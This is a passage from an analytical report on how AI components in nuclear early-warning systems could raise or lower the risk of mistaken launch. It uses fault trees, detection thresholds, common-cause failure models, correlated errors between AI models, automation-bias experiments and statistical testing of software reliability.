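*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes one way this could happen, without estimating its frequency. In a proxy war, autonomous weapons could misidentify a target or attack a great power's forces without authorization, and sharing AI-enabled intelligence could draw the great powers further into the fighting. Lin is concerned about AI that helps one country find another's missile submarines. Those submarines are valuable because they could survive a first strike and retaliate. If AI made them easy to find, their owner would have more reason to fear such a strike and might be more willing to launch on an uncertain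 warning.

That readiness is event L in the example tree, and a Soviet program called VRYAN is an early example of software that may have affected it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe it as a KGB computer program that tracked the balance of forces and was supposed to show leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit data that fitted the leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war. The program's assessments then strengthened that belief, as they could have done even if every calculation was correct. Soviet fears peaked during a NATO exercise in 1983.

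Technology can also make leaders less ready to launch. According to former Soviet officers whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, Perimeter, the "Dead Hand" system, was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to use their weapons before losing them. Leaders who are sure they could retaliate later can wait. In the fault tree for ordinary false alarms, Perimeter would therefore lower L, but it also created the separate path to a mistaken launch that Barrett drew in 2016.

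A leader might instead automate a launch to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested such threats on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat against countries that came to Estonia's aid. All three experiments gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or more effective than threats that humans would carry out. Their *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) concludes that states may be tempted to build such systems.

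The experiments measured how people respond to a threat, so they are weak evidence about whether any leader would make one. But in the tree, a machine that launched on every alarm that got past the officers would raise the risk tenfold, as L's RAW of 10 implies. If it bypassed the officers as well, the country could expect a mistaken launch every 32 years.

### Missed attacks and the detection threshold

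A classifier typically gives each signal a score and reports a missile if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks.

To illustrate this trade, suppose the scores of harmless signals and real attacks follow bell curves of equal width, with averages five standard deviations apart. Engineers could then choose any row of the next table by moving the threshold. The rest of the example tree stays the same.

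| False indications accepted (A) | Real attacks missed | Mistaken launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.00121 |
| 1% (example tree) | 0.4% | 0.00031 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.00022 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.000211 |

If mistaken launches are the only criterion, each row of the table is an improvement on the one above it, and the best classifier would be one that is switched off. It would accept no false indications and create no false tracks, so its FV would be zero, but it would also give the country no warning.

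The last step in the table prevents only 0.000009 mistaken launches a year but raises the share of attacks missed by 7 percentage points. If a missed attack were as bad as a mistaken launch, this step would be worthwhile only if real attacks came less often than once in about 8,000 years. Choosing a threshold therefore requires an estimate of how often attacks occur and a judgment about how bad each error is, and a fault tree for mistaken launch contains neither. Missed attacks need their own tree, with a top event such as "a real attack goes unreported".

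The same limitation applies to risk-reduction measures that do not involve AI. In its summary of the 2013 study, IEET, a technology ethics institute, says that before recommending moving submarines or lowering alert levels, analysts should check how each would affect other risks, including deliberate nuclear war.

Countries may choose different thresholds. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a surprise attack that could disarm them. A country confident that its weapons would survive can tolerate more missed warnings. Lin argues that a country without silo-based missiles would have less reason to launch on warning, so an erroneous warning would be less dangerous, whatever software produced it.

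A stricter classifier is not necessarily better. If engineers improved the classifier until the two averages were six standard deviations apart, it could accept 1 percent of false indications and miss only about 0.01 percent of attacks, instead of 0.4 percent. Testers who measured only the false-alarm rate could not tell this real improvement from a change of threshold.

### When correct working helps cause the accident

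The example tree has only AND and OR gates, so repairing a component can never make the top event more likely. Engineers call a tree coherent if it has this property and every component can affect the outcome. A non-coherent tree can also contain NOT gates, which let a working component contribute to the top event. Instead of minimal cut sets, it has prime implicants, the smallest combinations of failures and working states that cause the top event.

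Beeson and Andrews (2003), in *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis*, give the example of a pipe carrying high-pressure gas. When gas leaks, a controller closes an isolation valve to cut off the flow. If the valve fails to close, the gas keeps escaping and may meet a source of ignition. If it closes, the sudden stop can burst the pipe in front of the valve, where there is always a source of ignition. A relief valve is supposed to divert the gas before that happens. One prime implicant therefore combines a leak and a failed relief valve with an isolation valve and controller that both *work*.

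A research rocket can play a similar role in a launch tree. Suppose an analyst adds a harmless rocket launch, R, to the example tree, at an invented rate of 0.01 a year. The rocket is real, so the second sensor confirms it. A mistaken launch can then also result from R, H and L combined with an AI component that correctly detects the rocket. If the AI component misses 0.4 percent of rockets, this combination adds 0.01 × 0.996 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.0001 mistaken launches a year, and the total rises to 0.00041.

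The ordinary measures now give strange results for the event "the AI misses the rocket". If this event were certain, the total would fall back to 0.00031 a year, so its RAW is 0.76 and its Birnbaum importance is −0.0001 a year. The negative sign is correct because an AI component that detected nothing would prevent this kind of mistaken launch, although it would also miss an attack.

Beeson and Andrews handle such events by calculating separate values for failure and repair. In their version of Birnbaum importance, failure criticality is the probability that the system is working but would fail if the component failed. Repair criticality is the probability that the system is working but would fail if the component were *repaired*. In the rocket example, the failure value is zero and the repair value is 0.0001 a year. They split FV in the same way. The AI component's correct detection of the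 rocket has a repair FV of 0.24, because 24 percent of the risk comes from the prime implicant that contains it.

One measure of a component's overall importance is the sum of its failure and repair values. For an AI component, reporting the two values separately is better, because a high total could come from errors that engineers should reduce or from correct reports that they should not suppress.

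Vaurio (2016) compares several ways to extend Birnbaum importance and related measures to non-coherent systems, each with its own interpretation. *Components' Importance Measures for Initiating and Enabling Events in Fault Tree Analysis* (Contini and Matuzas, 2010) develops methods, for both coherent and non-coherent trees, that distinguish events that start an accident from those that allow it to continue. The AI component in the example tree can do either, through G or through A.

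An analyst could avoid the NOT gate by naming the event "the AI reports the rocket". The arithmetic would be the same, but the event would look like an ordinary fault, and someone might try to eliminate it. The better remedy for the rocket is to lower H, for example by making sure the officers receive advance notice of launches.

Non-coherent measures still describe a single tree that already includes the AI. To find out whether AI has lowered or raised the risk, an analyst has to compare a tree with the AI to one without it, and allow any of the probabilities to differ between them.

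### The best case that AI lowers the risk

The case for AI starts with the faults of the system it would replace. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk of one under the existing semi-automated system. He adds that AI could quickly bring in intelligence about an adversary's readiness.

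This part of the case rests on A and G. Long gives no error rates, and the AI component should be compared with today's combination of software and operators, which may be much better than the screener who accepts 5 percent. But his reasoning does not require an extremely accurate AI component, only one that makes fewer errors than its predecessor.

Supporters also expect AI to give leaders more time. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that longer decision times could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes a similar argument for the United States and thinks better detection could help prevent close calls. In the formula for unresolved alarms, extending a 10-minute window to 12 minutes would cut the unresolved share from 5.7 to 3.2 percent, even if officers worked no faster. This argument depends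 on w and y, and it holds only if leaders use the extra time to check the warning.

L could also fall. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) suggests that AI could make retaliatory forces more resilient. Horowitz and colleagues mention communications networks that repair themselves after jamming or physical attack. They also suggest that better intelligence tools could reassure leaders that an adversary is not preparing to strike, which would prevent some crises or make them less dangerous.

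If all of this happened, most terms in both trees would improve. The main exception is E, because exercise or faulty data bypass the AI component.

### The best case that AI raises it

Critics can point to technical failures, which also concern A and G. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) considered the AI models of the time too unreliable for nuclear decision-making. Models have improved considerably since then, so general unreliability is now a weaker objection than the shortage of relevant data. Messmer notes that little data from nuclear crises exists, and Horowitz and colleagues note that there is none on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack. A component could perform well through years of calm and then meet unfamiliar signals in a crisis. In that case, A would be low on average but high when an error is most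 dangerous.

Pessimists have a stronger case, however, if they accept that the AI component is accurate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) warns that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough if AI and other technologies undermine the information people use to decide. In the example tree, this would raise H and L, and modest increases would be enough to cancel the AI component's benefit. If officers became less careful because they trusted the AI, a tendency called automation bias, H might rise from 0.1 to 0.15. If L rose by the same amount, the total would be 0.031 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0007 a year, the same as the risk with the human screener, even though the AI component would still accept only one false indication in 100.

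Speed could add to the danger. Horowitz and colleagues accept that a shorter launch process can give leaders more time to think, but point out that fewer steps can also mean fewer safeguards. The roundtable participants also feared that faster systems would leave less time for judgment and correction. This argument depends on a smaller w and on the loss of checks that H represents.

Finally, AI could make crises more frequent. Saltini describes a security dilemma in which one country's advances in AI lead others to match them, find ways to disrupt them or change their own military doctrines. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI could expose weapons an adversary had counted on hiding, and so create pressure to use them early. These effects would raise the crisis probability and L, and could do so even if no country put AI into its warning system.

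The optimistic and pessimistic cases can therefore assume the same accuracy for the AI component and still imply different levels of risk. Engineers can partly measure A, G and y before a country installs the system, at least for conditions they can simulate. The window that leaders will allow, the frequency of crises and the value of L depend on how people and rival governments respond afterward. A favorable test result is good evidence for the optimistic claims about filtering and speed, but it doesn't address most of the pessimistic case.

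## Failures that AI components share with each other and with their operators

The example tree multiplies the failure probabilities of its barriers, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently. The AI component accepts 1 natural false indication in 100 (event A) and the second-sensor check misses 1 false track in 100 (event S), so under this assumption 1 indication in 10,000 gets past both. But the check examines only tracks that the AI component has accepted. If those tracks are unusually deceptive, the check will miss more than 1 in 100 of them.

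### Why multiplying understates the risk

Two barriers can fail together without sharing a defect. Suppose 1 natural indication in 100 looks much like a missile, and each barrier accepts 90 percent of these deceptive indications but only 0.1 percent of the rest. Each barrier's overall failure probability is still about 0.01. But both accept a deceptive indication with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so about 81 natural indications in 10,000 get past both, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the barriers failed independently.

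A shared defect, such as an error in the training data of both barriers, has the same effect. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when several components fail at once for one shared reason. The simplest way to include it in a fault tree is the beta-factor model, which the reactor engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its backup. If each of two components fails with probability p, then

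P(both fail) = βp + (1 − β)²p²

The term βp covers shared failures, and (1 − β)²p² covers separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both components fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. This is nearly eleven times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. Shared failures account for over 90 percent of the total, even though only one in ten of each component's failures is shared.

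### A second check on the same AI model

Suppose the country runs the second-sensor check on the same AI model as the first classifier, and β is 0.1. Like the rest of the tree, this value is invented. The analyst adds a basic event, C, for the shared failure, with a probability of 0.001, and reduces the probabilities of A and S to 0.009 each.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Mistaken launches a year |
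|---|---|---|
| {I, C, H, L} | 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.001 |
| {I, A, S, H, L} | 100 × 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.000081 |
| {G, S, H, L} and {G, C, H, L} | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| {E, H, L} | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| **Total** | | **0.00129** |

The total is four times the original tree's 0.00031, although neither check has become less accurate. The shared failure has a Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) of 0.78. Its risk achievement worth (RAW) is about 775, because if the failure were certain to occur, every natural false indication would reach the officers and the country would have about one mistaken launch a year.

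| β | Mistaken launches a year |
|---|---|
| 0 (original tree) | 0.00031 |
| 0.01 | 0.00041 |
| 0.04 | 0.00070 |
| 0.1 | 0.0013 |
| 0.5 | 0.0052 |
| 1 | 0.0102 |

Above a β of about 0.04, the system has more mistaken launches than the one without AI, which has 0.0007 a year. At a β of 1, the second check never stops a natural indication that the first has accepted, so the two checks together stop no more of these indications than the first would alone.

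Adding more copies of the model would help little. A third copy would reduce the total only from 0.00129 to 0.00120, because all three would still accept the indications behind event C. Halving all of the model's classification errors would reduce the total more, but only to 0.00073.

The break-even value of 0.04 favors the system without AI because it assumes that the human screener and the second-sensor check fail independently. People can share errors too, for example if they learned from the same manual. If the screener and the check also had a shared failure with a probability of 0.001, the total without AI would be 0.0016, and the AI system with a β of 0.1 would again be safer. An analyst therefore has to look for shared failures in both systems.

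### Do separately built models make the same errors?

The country could buy the second check from another company. How much this would help depends on how often separately built models fail on the same inputs.

Researchers usually measure shared failures between AI models with the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two models fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that two models with the same small failure probability p both fail with probability about ρp + p². For rare failures this is almost the beta-factor formula, so a measured correlation can serve as a rough β.

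Researchers trained pairs of small neural networks to recognize handwritten letters and photographs of animals and vehicles. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when the two networks learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate ones. Changing a network's architecture or initial settings made almost no difference. In a separate experiment, five networks saw the same three-dimensional digits from different angles, and the average correlation was about 0.25. Different inputs therefore lowered the correlation more than different training data did.

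The team also tried to train networks to make different errors. Under the strongest pressure to differ, the correlation dropped below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 percent.

These were small networks from 2021. For larger models, most of the evidence comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

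This measure is calculated only from cases in which both models are wrong, so it can't replace β, which depends on how often both are wrong. If the models can give only two answers, missile or harmless, they always agree when both are wrong.

Error consistency, a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on, comes closer:

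k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When both models have the same error rate, k equals the error correlation. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers, applied it to 130 language models, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

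Newer studies mostly agree that language models from different companies make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. Among leading models from different companies, errors had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

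Some pairs of AI models share fewer failures than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models strayed from the expected response on 62 tasks. Drift was strongly correlated among most of the leading models, at 0.90 on average, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Independence therefore depends on the pair and the task, so a buyer would have to measure it.

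### More models and second looks

Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk of shared failure when there are more than two models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 were wrong on 3.3 percent of questions. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 0.11 percent. Errors in the benchmark's answer key could explain some of the gap, because a wrong key marks correct answers as failures.

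Majority votes have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a vote among 17 models that answer questions about images beat the best model by only 0.41 percentage points. On 2.5 percent of the questions, related models outvoted the best model every time it was right.

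Rerunning the same model helps even less. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models that locate objects in images by clicking on them, and a second call repeated 64 to 83 percent of a model's errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models followed colored paths through an image. When two runs of one model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of colors in 42 to 74 percent of cases. A country would gain very little by rerunning its classifier on the same satellite image, although a second sensor would at least supply a different image.

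Programs written by AI can also share defects. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages, using models from several companies, and ran each on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with 115 expected under independence. Many had made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle around them.

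Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because their members had the same bug.

### From benchmarks to missile warning

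The table shows what the example total would be if β equaled some of these correlations.

| Pair of checks | Error correlation | Mistaken launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks, same training images | 0.71–0.74 | 0.007–0.008 |
| Two networks, separate training images | 0.57–0.66 | 0.006–0.007 |
| Language-model judges from different companies | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Networks that see an object from different angles | 0.25 | 0.003 |

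All of these totals are well above the 0.0007 for the system without AI, but they do not apply directly to a warning system. Benchmarks contain many hard or ambiguous items, on which models tend to fail together. The small networks were wrong on 9 to 34 percent of images, and correlations may differ for a classifier that is wrong on 1 percent. Most importantly, a satellite and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit do. For example, sunlight on clouds can cause a false detection by a satellite but does not affect a radar.

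Some features of missile warning could cause AI components to fail together. Two companies might train their classifiers on the same few test launches and simulations. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues for treating AI as a dependent failure mode, because a flaw in the data or the model can affect every function that uses it. An enemy could also design a decoy to deceive two sensors at once.

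Different models can fail together if they receive the same bad evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about groups of AI agents that share a data feed or a search index. The NORAD exercise tape of 1979 was such evidence. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults of cameras, radars and laser scanners by origin. These include timing mismatches between sensors and combinations of faults, which can undermine redundancy even when the sensors work on different physical principles.

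The benchmark results are therefore good evidence against assuming independence, but they can't be used to estimate β reliably. A rough comparison is still informative because the break-even value in the example is only 0.04. Even the correlation between networks with different views would have to fall by a factor of six to reach it. Gottschalk and colleagues add that proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much test data as testing the whole system directly.

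A person may be a more independent check than another model. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people's errors on distorted images resemble other people's errors more than they resemble almost any model's. *LAION-C* (2025) measured an error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models, which is low compared with the other values in the table but far from zero. People in both studies judged the images without seeing a model's answer, but officers in a warning center would see it.

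### Automation bias as a dependent failure

Automation bias makes the officers' errors depend on the AI component's errors. In the original tree, event H is the officers' failure to reject a false alarm, and its probability is always 10 percent. Suppose instead that they fail to reject 50 percent of the false alarms that the AI has endorsed. Exercise data and faulty data bypass the AI component, so H stays at 10 percent for the false alarms they cause.

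The AI component and the second-sensor check together let 0.011 false tracks a year reach the officers. These now cause 0.011 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00055 mistaken launches a year, and exercise and faulty data add 0.0002. The total is 0.00075, slightly more than for the system without AI. The two systems would cause the same number of mistaken launches if officers missed about 45 percent of the endorsed false alarms.

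The joint FV of the AI component's two failures, A and G, rises from 0.35 to 0.73, although the component's error rates are unchanged. An analyst who measured those rates perfectly but took the officers' reliability from before AI was introduced would miss this change.

Human reliability analysis, the branch of risk assessment that estimates how often people err, has long had a method for dependent errors. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC defines five levels of dependence between two successive tasks. If N is the probability that a person fails the later task considered alone, the handbook's formulas give the probability of failing it after the earlier task has failed. In the table, N is 0.1, the officers' usual failure probability.

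| Dependence | Formula | Officers miss | Mistaken launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 0.00031 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 0.00036 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% | 0.00045 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 0.00081 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.0013 |

In the example, AI reduces the risk if the dependence is moderate and increases it if the dependence is high. But Swain and Guttmann wrote the formulas for human tasks in reactors, so applying them to a person who follows a machine is an extrapolation. Bye (2026) asks in *AI and Operational Boundaries* whether analysts can still use traditional methods for the human part or must analyze the person and the AI as one system. The choice matters here because a separate analysis of the officers would produce only N.

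Shared failures and automation bias multiply each other's effects. Shared failures alone, with a β of 0.1, raise the total by about 0.001 mistaken launches a year, and automation bias alone raises it by 0.0004. With both, 0.109 false tracks a year reach the officers, who miss half of them. The total is then 0.0057 mistaken launches a year, eight times the risk without AI. To match the system without AI at this β, officers would have to miss fewer than 5 percent of the endorsed false alarms, which would require them to be more skeptical than before.

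### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on automation bias in a security setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. People's reliance on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the aid was described as highly competent. Because the participants were members of the public, the experiment is better evidence about who over-trusts AI than about how often trained officers would.

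Medicine has the most controlled experiments on how professionals respond to automated advice. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a baseline accuracy of 73 percent. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. In another, 30 medical residents read electrocardiograms, and their accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent when the computer's interpretation was wrong. Across several studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases.

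AI advice can also help a great deal. In a trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 raised accuracy on a chest-pain case from 47 to 65 percent for one patient and from 63 to 80 percent for another. For a launch tree, however, the analyst needs the officers' error rate when the AI is wrong, rather than an average over all cases, because the AI is wrong whenever it endorses a false alarm.

If wrong advice raised the officers' miss rate by the same 11.3 points as in Jabbour's study, the rate would be about 21 percent and the example total would be 0.00043, still better than without AI. The assumed 50 percent is pessimistic by this standard, but the clinicians in the study worked without time pressure and hadn't spent years with a system that was almost always right. Stein describes how years with such a system can teach people that checking is usually unnecessary.

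Evidence from settings closer to missile warning is more worrying. In cockpit simulations, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying they would not. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the American Patriot air defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in two incidents, killing three people. A later analysis found that unwarranted trust in the system's automated classification of targets was a primary cause. It attributed that trust to training and organizational culture as well as individual mistakes. These cases show that experienced operators can accept a machine's wrong identification of a threat, but they don't provide a rate for H.

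### What reduced the bias

Some obvious remedies worked poorly. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who received explanations along with the biased advice were still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice alone. Experts were less vulnerable than novices but still made the same kinds of error. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. When command posts confer, their agreement therefore adds little evidence that an AI assessment is correct if they have all seen that same assessment.

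Personal accountability was more effective. People who felt responsible for the result were less likely to overlook what the machine had missed or to follow its wrong advice. Being responsible only for following procedure did not have the same effect. Stein also reports that pilots benefited more from training in which the automation failed than from warnings that it could fail. Neither measure eliminated the bias.

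For important findings, Stein recommends that a qualified person form an opinion before seeing the AI's output. In the example tree, one officer could read the direct sensor feeds first, which would bring H for endorsed alarms closer to the usual 10 percent. But Stein was writing about safety reviews that last months. In a warning center, the time to decide is measured in minutes, and the extra reading would use some of it.

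Stein also proposes inserting deliberate errors to test whether reviewers notice them. On a live warning line, this could cause a false alarm, as NORAD's test messages did when a chip failed in June 1980. Running such tests on a simulator with no connection to the live displays would be safer.

### Can redundancy itself cause accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Redundancy can increase both complexity and coupling because every backup adds parts and connections.

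Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases is a B-52 bomber that circled near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that commanders could tell whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack or a broken line. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed near the base with four nuclear weapons aboard. None produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, commanders might have lost both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

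In another case, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States hurriedly turned additional radars toward Cuba to improve warning. On October 28, 1962, operators at one of them, in New Jersey, mistakenly reported a missile heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of a Cuban launch when a satellite came over the horizon.

Sagan later added that people check less carefully when they expect someone else to check, and that organizations take more risks when redundancy makes them feel safer. The experiments with teams support the idea that adding people may not add vigilance. A government would be taking more risk in this way if it shortened its decision time because it trusted its AI.

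Fault trees can represent much of this. The beta factor covers shared failures, a separate H for endorsed alarms covers inattentive checking, and a backup's own false alarms become new initiating events. Suppose the country adds an independent check that stops 90 percent of the false tracks that would otherwise reach the officers, preventing 0.0001 mistaken launches a year. If the new equipment also puts faulty data on the display once a century, it causes 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 mistaken launches a year, which cancels the benefit.

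Newer methods handle more complicated dependence. Andrews and Lunt (2024), in *Calculation of the System Unavailability Measures of Component Importance*, call the usual assumption of independence "extremely limiting". Their example includes two pumps that share a load. If one fails, the other has to work harder and becomes more likely to fail. They model groups of dependent components separately, put the results back into the fault tree and calculate Birnbaum importance and RAW as usual. An analyst could similarly model a crisis as a load that makes the AI component, the officers and the leader more likely to fail at the same time.

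Perrow's argument still partly holds despite these replies, because an analyst can only model a dependence that someone has thought of. Sagan's critics, the high-reliability theorists, respond that some organizations, such as those that run aircraft carriers and air traffic control, manage complex and hazardous technology with very few accidents. But these organizations learn from constant operation, whereas no warning system has ever had to recognize a real nuclear attack.

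The beta factor partly accounts for causes that nobody foresaw. If one in ten failures of a certain type of pump involved several pumps failing together, that fraction includes failures from unpredicted causes, and the analyst doesn't have to name them. This method works for equipment with a long history of failures, but an AI model that engineers replace every year may never accumulate one.

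## Estimating how often an AI component fails

In the example tree, event A is the AI component accepting a natural false indication, and its value of 0.01 is invented. An analyst working on a real warning system would have to estimate that value, and an AI component does not fail the way a pump does.

### What a failure probability means for software

A pump can fail in conditions where it previously worked because its parts wear out, but software does not wear out. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, explain that a program fails when an input, combined with the program's internal state, triggers an existing defect. The failure recurs if the same conditions return. A trained classifier also repeats its errors under the same conditions, although they come from its training rather than from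 faulty code. However, a language model that chooses its words partly at random can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

In 2008 the NRC had Brookhaven National Laboratory convene a panel of experts on whether analysts can assign probabilities to software failures. The panel agreed that software failure is basically deterministic, but that doing so is reasonable because nobody knows all the variables well enough to predict each failure. The randomness comes from the inputs the software receives.

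A failure probability therefore depends on both the program and its mix of inputs, which engineers call the operational profile. In the earlier case, 1 natural indication in 100 looks much like a missile, and the AI component accepts 90 percent of these deceptive indications and 0.1 percent of the rest, so its failure probability is about 0.01. If deceptive indications became twice as common, for example because a new satellite viewed the clouds from a different angle, the probability would rise to 0.019 without any change to the software. A laboratory test that happened to include no deceptive indications would give an estimate of 0.001.

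The mix of inputs also differs between the branches of a fault tree. Chu and colleagues give the example of a reactor's protection system, which receives different patterns of pressure and temperature after a pipe break than after a steam-generator tube rupture, and so may be more likely to fail in one case than in the other. Similarly, an AI component may need one failure probability for calm periods and another for crises.

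### Testing a reactor's shutdown software

Chu and colleagues designed a test around this idea and applied it to a digital control system at Idaho National Laboratory. The system controls the cooling of an experiment in the Advanced Test Reactor and has to shut the reactor down if the cooling goes wrong.

The team based the mix of inputs on the reactor's existing fault tree. They took the 200 most frequent minimal cut sets that would require a shutdown, which made up about 99 percent of the total frequency, and drew 10,000 cases from them in proportion to how often each occurs. They then filled in details that a cut set leaves open, such as how long a valve takes to close, which could be from 15 to 45 seconds. They used a simulation of the cooling loop to turn each case into sensor signals, and fed these into the real system to see whether it ordered a shutdown in time.

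In the final run, the system never failed to shut down. It seemed to react late in 45 cases and early in 16, which the team traced to small inaccuracies in the hardware that converts the signals. An earlier run had produced one apparent failure to shut down. The team repeated that case 100 times, could not reproduce the failure, and attributed it to the test equipment.

The test depended heavily on the simulation, which always started with the reactor at full power and used one value to represent several redundant sensors. The team tested only whether the system would shut down the reactor when it should, and did not study needless shutdowns. In a launch tree, the failure that matters is a false alarm, so analysts would have to run the same procedure on harmless inputs.

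### What a run without failures shows

If a component fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299, this is just under 5 percent. A tester who sees no failure in 299 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.01. In general, the number of trials needed is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

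Showing that p is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure (3/0.0001). The same formula gives the limit that Barrett and colleagues derived from 37 years without a mistaken launch, which is 3/37, or about 0.08 mistaken launches a year.

A fault tree needs a value for p as well as an upper limit. The method that Barrett and colleagues used for events that have never happened provides one. It starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, Bayes's theorem weights each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that it would have produced this record. The weights have to add up to 1, which gives the density

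f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the mean of p, write q for 1 − p and integrate from 0 to 1:

mean = (n + 1) ∫ (1 − q) qⁿ dq = (n + 1) × [1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2)] = 1/(n + 2)

With no trials, the mean is 1/2, and with one it is 1/3. Barrett and colleagues used these as the average launch probabilities for crises and calm periods, respectively. NORAD counted six Threat Assessment Conferences from 1977 to 1983, and officers promoted none of them. Those six conferences alone would give a promotion probability of 1/8.

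Chu and colleagues started from the same assumption and counted no failures in 10,000 trials, which gave a mean failure probability of 1/10,002, or about 0.0001, with a 95 percent limit of 0.0003. With x failures in n trials, the mean is (x + 1)/(n + 2), so counting the one failure they could not reproduce would have doubled their estimate.

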